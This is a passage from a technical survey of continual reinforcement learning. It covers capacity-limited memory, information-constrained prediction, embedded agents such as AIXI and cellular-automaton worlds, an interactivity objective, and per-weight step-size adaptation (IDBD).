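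Even if weights are a form of memory, tracking can make better use of a limited amount of it than a fixed solution does. Suppose a house has 1,000 rooms with unrelated values, and a robot spends 100 steps in each room before moving on. A fixed solution must store 1,000 numbers to be right in every room. A tracker stores one number, the latest value it has seen, and is wrong only on the first step in each room, or 1% of the time. The tracker could also be described as a fixed rule that repeats a remembered value, but it would be the same agent, because that rule also learns the value of each new room.

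Which parts of an agent should keep changing depends on the agent and its environment. A simple recurrent layer with 512 units carries 512 values from one step to the next, but the connections between its units have 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. If the designer freezes the weights, only the 512 values, about 0.2% of the combined total, can store new information. Updating the weights makes more storage available, but it can also overwrite knowledge that the agent will need later.

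A fair comparison would give both agents the same total memory and computing time, and let the agent with frozen weights use them as well as possible. The 2007 experiments did not do this. They show that an agent can perform much worse if its weights are frozen and it has no other way to adapt, but not that weights are the best place to store temporary information.

### Agents that never stop searching

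Researchers often assume that learning should end. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes this as an implicit focus on agents that "find a solution, then stop learning", and proposes treating learning as adaptation instead. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) objects that this proposal does not use research on evolutionary algorithms, which could give the word "adaptation" more substance.

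*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* gives the contrast between stopping and continuing a mathematical form:

1. An agent is any rule λ that gives the probability of each action after each history h.
2. A basis is a set of such rules, which serve as the available behaviours. For a neural network, it could contain one behaviour for every possible setting of the weights.
3. A learning rule σ selects a behaviour from the basis after each history, and the agent acts on it: λ(h) = σ(h)(h).
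4. The agent reaches the basis if, after at least one history that can actually occur, it acts like a single member of the basis for ever. An agent that never does so is a continual learner relative to that basis.
5. A problem is continual, relative to the basis, if all the best agents available to the designer are continual learners.

The definition implies that no member of the basis is itself a best agent, since a member has reached the basis from the start.

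The paper illustrates this with ten small mazes that have the same positions but different walls and rewards. The environment switches to another maze with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent cannot see which maze it is in. Averaged over 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. The paper calls this conclusion unsurprising, because a policy that is best in one maze is no longer best after a switch.

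### How the verdict depends on the basis

The flipping target shows how much the definition depends on the choice of basis. The best possible agent predicts 0.99 after a 1 and 0.01 after a 0. Here are two ways to describe it:

| Members of the basis | What the best agent does | Is the problem continual? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant predictions | Switches between 0.01 and 0.99 for ever | Yes |
| Pairs of predictions, one for use after a 0 and one for use after a 1 | Uses the pair (0.01, 0.99) from the start | No |

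The environment, the agent and its predictions are the same in both rows. The paper proves that every continual problem has another basis that makes it non-continual, except in the special case where the only available agents are those in the basis and the best agents.

A fixed routine can also count as endless learning under the definition. In the two-button problem, the best agent alternates between red and green. If the basis consists of "always press red" and "always press green", this agent never settles on either, so it counts as a continual learner. Conversely, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of settling counts as having stopped, because settling in one possible history is enough. The paper mentions variants that would require an agent to stop with high probability, or only to come close to a member of the basis.

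The paper defends the dependence on a basis by conjecturing that any definition of continual learning needs some arbitrary point of reference. It also argues that the choice is far from arbitrary in practice, because designers are limited by the networks they can build and the learning rules they can run. The definition is useful to someone who has already chosen a network, because they can use it to ask whether the best agent would keep changing the weights.

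But the answer then depends on both the environment and the network. If the designer adds a unit that remembers the last target, the basis grows and the answer can change. The big world hypothesis would need the stronger result that no basis within the agent's resource limits contains a best agent. The definition alone cannot establish this, because it does not limit the memory of the learning rule σ, which may use the whole history.

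### When a finite agent has converged

In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent has converged when its action probabilities or values in each environment state stop changing. An agent that cannot see these states needs another criterion. Abel and colleagues propose two, one based on the agent's behaviour and one on its performance, for agents with finitely many states and a fixed update function.

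An agent's behaviour can be measured by the fewest agent states needed to reproduce everything the agent might do from time t onwards. This number never rises as t increases, because any machine that reproduces the agent's behaviour from one time onwards also reproduces it from any later time. Since the number is whole and at least 1, it eventually stops falling, and its final value is the agent's limiting size. An agent that always predicts 0.5 has a limiting size of 1, and one that repeats the last target has a limiting size of 2.

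By this criterion, every finite agent converges, including those that keep changing their weights forever. The tracker of the flipping target has converged from the first step, since it always needs two states. An agent can therefore converge in behaviour while still learning in the sense defined earlier. The limiting size measures how much of its memory the agent continues to use.

For performance, Abel and colleagues compare the agent's expected future reward across different visits to the same agent state. They call the largest difference from time t onwards the agent's distortion. Δ, by contrast, concerns the optimal action values. Distortion also never rises as t increases, so it always approaches a limit.

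Suppose an agent always predicts 1 for the flipping target, and its reward is minus the squared error. It has one state, and its behaviour never changes, but its expected error on the next step is 0.01 if the last target was 1 and 0.99 if it was 0. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted reward differs by about 8.3 between the two cases, and this difference never shrinks. The tracker keeps changing its weight, but its future is more predictable as measured by distortion. Its distortion is zero because its state contains the last target, so its expected reward is the same whenever it returns to a state.

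An agent with finite memory cannot accumulate knowledge forever. With k bits of memory, including its weights, it has only 2ᵏ possible states, so within 2ᵏ steps it must return to one it has already been in. Once its memory is full, it can store something new only by giving up something old.

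## What to retain when memory is limited

An agent whose memory is full has to choose what to keep. This choice is easier to analyse mathematically if the limit is on how much information the memory holds rather than on the memory's size. Kumar et al. and *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* both take this approach.

### A limit on information

The entropy used earlier for guesses extends to any random quantity as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. The mutual information between the agent state and the history is

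I(x; h) = H(h) − H(h | x),

where H(h | x) is the average entropy that h still has for someone who knows x. The constraint is that I(x; h) may not exceed B bits at any time step.

Every agent with B bits of memory meets this constraint, but some agents that meet it need far more than B bits. Suppose the cleaning robot must remember which of its 1,023 parts, if any, is faulty, and that none is faulty 99% of the time. It needs ten bits to store any of the 1,024 possibilities. But its memory contains only about 0.18 bits of information on average, because the answer is nearly always "none". The robot therefore meets the constraint with B = 0.2, even though it needs ten bits of memory.

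The two kinds of limit differ less at large scale. If 100,000 such robots pooled their memory and used short codes for common cases, they would need about 18,100 bits on average and would almost never need more than 20,000. Kumar et al. use a similar argument to justify an information limit for very large agents, such as language models with a trillion weights.

In this model, some kinds of memory don't count towards B. A clock that counts forever doesn't count, even though no finite memory can hold it, because its reading is the same whatever the agent has observed and so contains no information about the history. The update rule f and everything else the designer knew in advance don't count either. The smallest error possible under the constraint is therefore a lower bound on the error of an agent with B bits of memory.

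### What memory is for

Kumar et al. want an agent to earn the highest long-run average reward that a fixed amount of computation per step allows. They leave the exact form of the limit open because memory or communication between processors may matter more in some systems.

Under this objective, information is valuable only if it increases later reward. Many tests of continual learning measure how well an agent still performs old tasks, but losing a skill it will never need again doesn't reduce its later reward. Even a skill that it will need again may be worth giving up if the agent can relearn it quickly. For example, a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it for a year-long project. Similarly, a network that predicts electricity prices may be too small to store the patterns of two seasons, so it may do best by relearning each season's patterns when that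 season arrives.

A limit on information rules out even some simple statistics, such as an exact running average. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads in t tosses is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to t, so the exact average contains log₂(t + 1) bits. This is about 10 bits after 1,000 tosses and 20 after a million, and it eventually exceeds any fixed limit B.

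Rounding keeps the average within the memory limit but can stop the agent from learning. If the agent rounds to the nearest 1/1,024 after every toss, then after 2,048 tosses each new toss changes the average by less than half a rounding step, so rounding removes every change and the estimate stays fixed.

### What the agent forgot and what it never took in

Kumar et al. divide prediction error into these two parts. In their setting, the agent's actions do not affect what it observes, and it makes the best possible use of x to assign a probability to each possible next observation. Its error is how much worse its predictions are than the best predictions from the whole history, measured in average bits per step.

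At each step, the agent combines its old state x with a new observation o to form a new state x′. Let F be everything it will observe afterwards. In a process whose statistics do not change over time, the long-run error is

I(F; x | x′, o) + I(F; o | x′).

The first term is the useful information the agent forgot, which was in the old state but which the agent can no longer get from the new state or the latest observation. The second term is the useful information in the latest observation that the agent did not take in. Their sum is all the useful information the agent had available during the update and did not keep.

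In the flipping-target problem, where the target changes with probability 0.01, an agent that always predicts 0.5 stores nothing, so it has nothing to forget. Its whole error of 0.92 bits per step comes from ignoring the targets it sees. An agent that stores the latest target and predicts with probability 0.99 that it will stay the same has no error from forgetting or from ignoring new targets. It discards the previous target at every step, but that target wouldn't improve its predictions once it knows the new one. Forgetting therefore counts as an error only if the lost information would have improved a later prediction.

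### A tracker with a noisy memory

Kumar et al. work out both errors for an agent that tracks a drifting quantity s. At each step,

s′ = ηs + noise, and o = s + noise.

The closer η is to 1, the more slowly s changes. The agent uses the same update as the earlier tracker, moving x towards each observation by a fraction α of the difference.

If x is an exact real number, the agent never forgets anything, because the new x and the latest observation determine the old x. But no computer can store the infinitely many digits of an exact real number, so Kumar et al. add random noise to x at every update to imitate rounding. To keep I(x; h) at B bits, the noise must make up a fraction 4^(−B) of the variance of x, which is a quarter for one bit.

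Suppose s has a variance of 1, the observation noise has a variance of 0.25, and η = 0.9. With the best step size, their formulas give these errors for predicting the next observation:

| Capacity in bits | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.55 |

Each extra bit removes three quarters of the error that unlimited capacity could still avoid, so an agent with three bits predicts almost as well as one with no limit.

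A larger step size α makes the agent take in more of each observation but forget more of what it knew, except that both effects reverse slightly as α approaches 1. Kumar et al. prove that the best step size is the same for every capacity B. The noise multiplies the squared correlation between x and the next observation by 1 − 4^(−B) whatever the step size, so the same step size gives the highest correlation at every capacity. That step size is about 0.59 for η = 0.9 and 0.25 for η = 0.99.

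This result assumes that the amount of noise adjusts to the step size so that the agent always uses exactly B bits. If the noise level is fixed instead, the best step size is larger when that level is higher. IDBD, which adjusts its own step size, then settles on one that is wrong for the capacity limit. Kumar et al. correct this with an extra term, but calculating the term requires knowing η, and algorithms like IDBD are meant to find a good step size without that knowledge. They also don't count the memory used to store the step size.

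### The best estimate under the limit

*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* looks for the best agent of any kind and allows several hidden quantities at once. The equations become

s′ = As + noise, and o = Cs + noise,

where s and o are now lists of numbers, A and C are matrices, and all the noise is Gaussian. The agent must estimate s with the smallest average squared error. It knows A, C and the noise levels from the start.

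Without a capacity limit, the best method is the Kalman filter. It calculates s̄, the expected value of s given the history, by updating its previous estimate with each new observation. With a limit, the agent needs a less precise estimate ŝ. The paper first solves a relaxed problem, in which the agent may reread its whole history at every step, provided that ŝ contains at most B bits of information about it. For a single hidden quantity, let λ be the variance of s̄. The best estimate is then

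ŝ = (1 − 4^(−B)) s̄ + ε,

where ε is independent Gaussian noise with variance 4^(−B) (1 − 4^(−B)) λ. The argument has three steps:

1. The error of ŝ is the error of the Kalman estimate, which no agent can avoid, plus the average of (s̄ − ŝ)². Only the second part depends on the agent's choice.
2. Halving the standard deviation of a Gaussian quantity lowers its entropy by one bit. B bits of information can therefore reduce the variance of the uncertainty about s̄ from λ to 4^(−B) λ at best.
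3. The formula achieves this. Shrinking s̄ contributes an error of 16^(−B) λ, and the noise contributes (4^(−B) − 16^(−B)) λ, for a total of 4^(−B) λ.

With λ = 4 and one bit, the agent multiplies the Kalman estimate by ¾ and adds noise with a variance of ¾. Its added error is 1. The noise is needed because without it ŝ would contain every digit of s̄, which is far more than one bit. The agent shrinks the estimate because when a noisy value is far from the average, noise probably accounts for part of the distance.

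An agent with only one bit of memory can do no better than store whether s̄ is positive or negative and guess 1.6 or −1.6, which gives an added error of about 1.45. An agent that encodes many such estimates together can get the added error close to 1 for each, using an average of one bit per estimate.

### Updating without the history

A real agent cannot reread its history, so it has to calculate each new ŝ from the old one and the latest observation. Some of the old noise therefore carries over into the new estimate. The paper gives two conditions under which the agent still does as well as one that rereads everything. It must be able to update the parts of the estimate it retains without using the parts it has dropped, and the noise that carries over must not exceed the noise that the best solution allows at the next step. The agent can then add fresh noise to reach that level.

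Both conditions always hold when there is a single hidden quantity. They also hold in the long run when there are several, if these evolve and are observed independently. In the example with η = 0.9, the Kalman filter multiplies its old estimate by about 0.41, so only 17% of the noise variance carries over. The noisy tracker with its best step size is the same solution on a different scale. The conditions are sufficient, but whether they are necessary is an open question.

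The paper covers only prediction and leaves problems where the agent also chooses actions to future work. It also gives the agent A and C without counting them against its memory, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn them and store them within the same B bits.

### How to divide the capacity

When there are several independent quantities, the agent has to divide B between them. If estimate i has variance λᵢ and receives Bᵢ bits, the total added error is Σ 4^(−Bᵢ) λᵢ. A little extra capacity reduces an estimate's added error in proportion to its current size, so the agent should always give it to the estimate with the largest added error. In the best division there is a level D such that

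Bᵢ = ½ log₂(λᵢ / D) if λᵢ is greater than D, and Bᵢ = 0 otherwise.

Every estimate that receives capacity ends up with an added error of D, and the others keep their full variance.

Suppose there are two estimates with variances 4 and 1, and one bit in total:

| Bits for the first | Bits for the second | Added errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| ½ | ½ | 2 and ½ | 2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 and ¼ | 4.25 |

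The agent should give the whole bit to the first estimate, which leaves each estimate with an added error of 1. It should split any second bit equally between them, because both now benefit equally from more capacity.

The paper applies this rule to 300 hidden quantities in three groups of 100. In one test, the groups differ only in how slowly their quantities change, with persistence factors of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. By the formulas above, the slowest group should receive all the capacity until the total reaches about 118 bits, and the fastest should receive none until the total reaches about 223 bits. Slow quantities drift further from their average, so there is more about them to remember.

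Another test varies how clearly the agent observes each group. All the quantities have a variance of about 10.3, but their Kalman estimates have variances of 10.2, 7.8 and 3.3, from the clearest group to the noisiest. The agent should spend the least capacity on the group it is most uncertain about, because the agent's history contains little information about that group.

When quantities affect each other, the agent can share information between them. In a final test, the 300 quantities consist of 100 pairs, in which one quantity influences the other, and 100 single quantities. Each pair receives more than twice the capacity of a single quantity, and the ratio is higher when capacity is scarcer. When total capacity is very small, the conditions for updating without the history fail, and the best division is unknown.

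### A test environment that stays too big

In the examples with one hidden quantity, an agent with a few bits of capacity performs almost as well as one with unlimited capacity, so these environments are not big in the sense of the big world hypothesis. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes two requirements for an artificial environment for testing small agents more realistically.

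One requirement is that there should be no diminishing returns to capacity. Let L(B) be the smallest average prediction error that any agent with capacity B can achieve. An environment is k-complex if L(B) stays between two constant multiples of 1/Bᵏ as B grows. In a 1-complex environment, an agent of any size needs about ten times its capacity to cut its error to a tenth. The definition is based on the finding that language models' errors fall as a power of the computation used to train them.

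"No diminishing returns" applies only to proportional improvements. If L(B) = 1/B, each doubling of capacity halves the error, but going from 10 to 20 bits lowers it by 0.05, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005. The important difference from the earlier examples is that much more error remains. With ten bits, 1/B is 0.1, while 4^(−B) is about one millionth.

We can use the rule for dividing capacity to construct an environment that is 1-complex when measured by squared error, although neither paper does this. The environment contains an endless list of independent quantities whose Kalman estimates have variances 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Storing the first n estimates in the best way takes about 1.44n bits and leaves an added error of about 2/n, or roughly 2.9/B. Each quantity is simple on its own, but an agent with more memory can always reduce its error by storing more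 estimates.

The other requirement is that the best agent with finite capacity should never stop learning. Kumar and colleagues express this as I(o; x′ | x) staying above zero in the long run, which means the agent keeps taking in information from new observations. They also prefer environments where an agent with unlimited capacity would eventually have nothing left to learn. Permuted MNIST, a common test, does not meet this standard because it rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way for each task, so even an agent with unlimited capacity has to keep learning.

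However, an agent that only stores the latest value of a target that keeps flipping also takes in information forever, even though its update rule never changes. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't show whether an agent must keep adjusting its weights or needs only ordinary memory.

Kumar and colleagues propose Rule 110 as an example environment. It is an infinite row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours read 000, 100 or 111, and 1 otherwise. With a suitable starting row, this system can carry out any computation. The agent sees a finite stretch of cells and must predict their future values, which also depend on cells it cannot see. Kumar and colleagues argue that this environment meets both requirements, but they do not prove that its error follows a power law.

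The simulated version is much smaller, a ring of 32 cells of which the agent sees 16. Every 100 steps, it restarts from the next whole number written in binary. Neural networks were trained to predict up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling a network's depth or width roughly halved its error.

This experiment does not test the information limit, because nothing in the simulation is random. Anyone who knows the rule and the starting numbers can calculate every row, so the history contains no information in the mathematical sense. By the paper's definition, even an agent with B = 0 has no error. The networks made errors because they had not learned to carry out the calculation, though the larger ones came closer to doing so.

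### Where computation is the tighter limit

The same gap between information and computation appears in Go. The board is visible and the rules are known, so a player needs almost no information about earlier moves and could play perfectly under a limit close to zero bits. Kumar et al. recognise a separate "inferential" error, which arises when an agent uses the information in x poorly, but they assume this error is zero when they separate forgotten from ignored information. The information limit is therefore a better description of agents that cannot remember enough than of agents that cannot work out what their information implies.

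The information in a real network is also hard to measure. The memory its weights occupy is only an upper limit, and Kumar et al. expect the true figure to be far lower, because much of a network's size serves to make training easier. They note that a small network often performs much better when it learns to imitate a large one than when it learns from the original data. This means the small network has room for the better solution, even though ordinary training does not find it.

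To measure the information directly, researchers would have to train the same network on many different histories and compare the resulting weights. If a thousand runs produced a thousand different sets of weights, the entropy estimated from their frequencies would be only about 10 bits, even if the true value were in the billions. A designer could instead enforce a limit by adding noise to the weights, but the simple formulas for converting noise into bits apply to linear systems with Gaussian noise, not to deep networks.

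Kumar et al. consider computation the tighter limit for many large systems, including language models, because training costs far more than disk space. They concede that a limit on computation does not strictly limit information. An agent could save its entire history but read only a few records at each step, and I(x; h) would then grow without bound. They argue that the two limits are linked in practice, because larger networks need more arithmetic for each update and larger external memories take longer to search.

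But this link can be weak. An agent can find any entry in a sorted list of a trillion records with about 40 comparisons, and doubling the list adds only one comparison. Such an agent has plenty of memory, and its main difficulty is deciding which record it needs and what to conclude from it.

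## Agents that are part of their environment

In the models so far, someone has to choose the agent's limit, such as B bits, and enforce it. An agent that is part of its environment is limited without anyone choosing a number. Alex Lewandowski and colleagues build a theory of continual learning on this fact in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They object that explicit limits can be arbitrary and hard to measure, and that such limits restrict what researchers can gain by making networks larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

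### Why a part cannot copy the whole

A robot's memory is part of the world it acts in. If the memory holds k bits and everything else holds m, a complete copy of the world's state takes k + m bits, so it cannot fit in the memory, however large k is. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach the same conclusion from self-modelling. A fully detailed model of the world would include a model of the agent, and that part alone would be as big as the whole agent.

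Bayesian learning starts with a collection of possible worlds and discards those that the observations rule out. An agent that cannot store even one complete world cannot learn this way.

However, the counting argument is about the world's state, and a huge state can have a short description. The cellular automaton Rule 110 takes eight bits to write down. An agent could know the rule and a simple starting row, yet be unable to work out the row after a trillion steps. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and still infer its consequences only very roughly.

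### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The opposite extreme is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), and AIXI drops any program that contradicts the history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. Suppose only two are left, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits, so the shorter one has four times the weight. If the shorter one predicts a reward of 1 for cleaning and the longer one predicts 0, AIXI expects 0.8.

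AIXI keeps its whole history and an infinite list of programs, so it never has to decide what to forget, but no computer can run it. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that it is not even "limit computable", meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses at its next action that always settles on the right one. One difficulty is that two actions may have exactly equal values, and a finite calculation cannot always establish such a tie. Leike and Hutter also define a version that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best. A program can approximate this version, but nobody can tell when its guesses have become good enough.

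*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not in the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

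Several researchers have tried to make such an agent part of its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, let the environment perform all the agent's computations. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a set of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that predict their own actions together with their observations, as parts of one universe.

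Agents that are part of their environment face a circularity, which also arises in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The agent in that paper predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. The proofs require one of its predictors to be correct, but which one is correct depends on how the agent acts, and its actions depend on the predictors. Known solutions to this circularity rely on idealized machines with unlimited computing power. They allow an agent to include itself in its beliefs, but don't establish what an agent with little memory should do.

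### A world that runs the agent

Lewandowski and colleagues define an environment and put a finite agent inside it. The environment is an infinite collection of cells, each containing one of a few symbols. At any time, all but finitely many cells are blank. The environment must be universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting arrangement. It must also be local, meaning that each cell's next symbol depends only on the current symbols in that cell and a fixed set of neighbours, and the same rule applies to every cell.

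Lewandowski and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. Since a pattern of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, some pattern can also run a learning agent. They use Life only to show that environments with both properties exist, and don't suggest that anyone should program agents this way.

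Locality makes it possible to count how much of the world an agent's own future depends on. Take a block of 10 by 10 cells, which can store 100 bits:

| Steps ahead | Outside cells that can affect the block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44 |
| 3 | 156 |
| 10 | 800 |
| 100 | 44,000 |

The block could not store all the outside cells that may affect its contents within three steps, even if it stored nothing else.

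The agent is an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states. Some of its cells store the agent state x, which here includes any learned weights. Others receive the observation o or display the action a. At each of its steps,

a = π(x, o) and x′ = f(x, o).

Suppose that during one such step, anything outside can affect the internal cells only through the input cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the content of the whole grid, the observation is the content of the input cells, and the grid's rule determines the next state. The agent is a policy with memory, so the earlier definitions of history and agent state still apply.

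The condition on the input cells is demanding, because a robot's chips can overheat or a falling shelf can break them without the cause passing through its camera. The proof excludes such cases, so the agent's memory is as well protected as AIXI's even though the agent is made of the same cells as its world.

They also prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space. An agent with three internal cells of two symbols each has eight internal states, so if its observation never changes, it must start repeating itself within eight steps. It could not walk ten steps down a featureless corridor and then turn. A larger agent has the same problem in a longer corridor. Because the agent is inside the grid, it also has a minimum size, so it cannot sense arbitrarily small details, and each of its steps may take several steps of the grid, so the world changes while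 it computes.

These proofs apply to finite agents of any size, and they avoid the objection that the world might be larger by only one bit, because they assume that the grid is infinite. That assumption is a limitation. The proofs also show only that the agent cannot produce some behaviour, not that it needs to. The robot that cleans twice and then docks needs three states, which fit in two cells, however large the grid is. To show that limited capacity creates a need for endless learning, Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent a different goal.

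### Interactivity

The goal uses algorithmic complexity. K(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string s and stops, and K(s | p) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can read p. Let the past be everything the agent has observed and done, and the future its next T observations and actions. Its interactivity is

K(future) − K(future | past).

The score is high if the future is complicated on its own but easy to work out from the past. For agents that observe only their own actions, and choose one bit per step for T = 1,000 steps, the approximate values are:

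| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| Repeats a stored random string of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | near 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent of capacity C can reach lies between αC and C, give or take a constant, where α is a fraction below 1. The upper limit holds because an agent cannot generate a string much more complex than itself. They prove the lower limit by describing an agent that uses part of its capacity to store recent history and the rest to search possible futures for one that is complex yet predictable from that history. A large enough increase in capacity therefore always allows higher interactivity.

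The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent produces its entire behaviour, but the definition of behaviour includes observations. Suppose a tiny agent observes a sequence of a million random bits that repeats endlessly. After the first pass, its next million observations have a complexity of about a million but are completely predictable from the earlier ones. The agent therefore scores about a million, whatever its capacity. The limit is guaranteed to hold only if the agent produces everything it observes.

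Another difficulty is that the agent that repeats a stored string never learns anything new, yet its score is close to the limit for its size, because it needs 1,000 bits for the string and only about ten to keep its place. This is consistent with the argument that an agent loses interactivity when it stops learning, but only because, in that argument, every change in the internal state counts as learning, including the movement of a place marker.

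### A version that an agent can compute

No program can compute K for all strings, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. Let b be the agent's latest observation and action, written as a list of numbers. A value function v predicts the discounted sum of future b's, just as an ordinary value function predicts rewards. Its temporal-difference error is

δ = b′ + γ v(b′) − v(b).

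The agent calculates this error twice for each of the next T steps. It uses weights frozen at the start for one calculation and weights that it updates after every step for the other. Its interactivity is then roughly

Σ (frozen δ² − learning δ²).

For a small example, let γ = 0, and let the prediction be a single weight w that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new action:

| Next four actions | Frozen error | Learning error | Interactivity |
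|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 4 | 6.70 | −2.70 |

Four zeros give the predictor nothing to learn. The alternating actions change too fast for it to track, so learning makes its predictions worse than those of a frozen predictor. After four 1s, w is about 0.94, so four more 1s would score almost nothing, while switching to −1 for four steps would score about 10. The agent therefore does best by choosing actions that its predictor gets wrong at first but can learn to predict.

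By the main theorem about this version, an agent maximizing it is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Lewandowski and colleagues connect these properties with the requirements for a big world simulator. For the value function, the need to keep learning follows directly from the formula, because if its weights stop changing, the frozen and learning errors are identical and the score is zero.

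They argue that a fixed policy produces a predictable sequence, so the value function can converge and leave nothing to gain. This holds only if the value function can represent the sequence. The single weight w cannot represent a fixed cycle of four 1s and four −1s. By the same arithmetic, that cycle scores about 3.4 on average for ever, although the policy never changes.

### The experiment

The experiment has no external environment. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and a policy network calculates the next action from it. The value function is linear and has a million weights, which the policy does not see. Each time step goes as follows:

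1. The policy generates a sequence of ten future actions.
2. The agent calculates the frozen and learning errors along this sequence.
3. It adjusts the policy's weights once to increase the difference between them. The calculation takes into account how each action would change the value function.
4. It takes one action with the new policy and updates the value function with TD(0).

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of deep policy network: one with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, and a linear one with the same kind of layers but no cut-off. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure. The linear policy sustained its interactivity, with actions that resembled a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear model could predict a short stretch of the wave, but predicting all of it required a linear model that kept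 learning.

Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, while deepening it raised interactivity a lot and also made it oscillate more. Extra depth lets a linear network move faster from one function to another, but not represent more functions, because several linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. If an update strengthens each layer by 10%, the output of a one-layer network grows by 10% and that of a four-layer network by 46%. Lewandowski and colleagues also attribute the gain to faster change. The extra "capacity" in this experiment is therefore mainly speed of adaptation, whereas their theorem for embedded automata concerns the number of internal states.

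They suggest that the ReLU policy's collapse may reflect loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training, but acknowledge that the training method could explain part of the difference. The networks had at most four layers, but adjusting the policy over ten future steps is like training a 40-layer network, which can be unstable. The linear value function may also favour linear policies because it is better suited to the patterns they produce. The result is a reason for caution about one common type of network under one training method, and weak evidence that linear networks are better continual learners in general.

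### From interactivity to ordinary reward

The test has a practical advantage over most benchmarks for continual learning because the agent itself creates the changes it has to deal with, and a more capable learner faces a harder task. Designers of other benchmarks usually have to invent a series of changes, and a large enough network may master them all.

But the need to keep learning comes from the objective. Interactivity rewards only improvement, so a predictor that stops improving gets nothing, however good its predictions are. A cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust has no such reason to keep learning. If it cleans twice and then docks for the rest of its life, its interactivity is close to zero, even if no other policy available to it would earn more reward.

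Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a certain level of interactivity can also learn any behaviour with the same or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximizes ordinary reward. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Comparing the two colours in the Parity Check problem is very simple, but a linear policy with fixed weights cannot do it, even if it sees both colours at once. A ReLU network can easily represent the comparison, yet the ReLU policy collapsed in the experiment and the linear one did not.

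They also propose interactivity as an extra reward that encourages exploration in ordinary environments. The agent would then have to learn a model of its surroundings or estimate interactivity directly. Their experiment measured only interactivity, so it is still unknown whether this extra reward would increase the agent's ordinary reward.

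## Algorithms that keep adapting

An agent that never stops learning has to compute an update at every step. If it has a million weights, a learning rule that does ten calculations per weight needs ten million per step, which a cheap processor can manage. A rule that compares every weight with every other needs a trillion. Stored experience also takes up memory that a small agent could use for more weights. Researchers who study tracking therefore look for algorithms that need little stored data and whose computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

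### A step size for every weight

The tracker of the flipping target had one weight and one step size. A single step size is a poor compromise when there are many weights. Suppose the robot uses twenty signals to predict how much dust it will find, but only one signal matters, and its relationship to the amount of dust changes over time. The weight for that signal should change quickly, while the other nineteen should stay near zero because moving them only adds error.

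Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced IDBD, which learns a separate step size for each weight. The prediction is a weighted sum of inputs uᵢ, and y is the target. At each step the agent does the following:

1. Compute the error, δ = y − Σ wᵢuᵢ.
2. Adjust the logarithm of each step size: βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ uᵢ gᵢ.
3. Set the step size to αᵢ = exp(βᵢ).
4. Update the weight: wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ uᵢ.
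5. Update a record of recent changes: gᵢ ← gᵢ [1 − αᵢuᵢ²]⁺ + αᵢ δ uᵢ.

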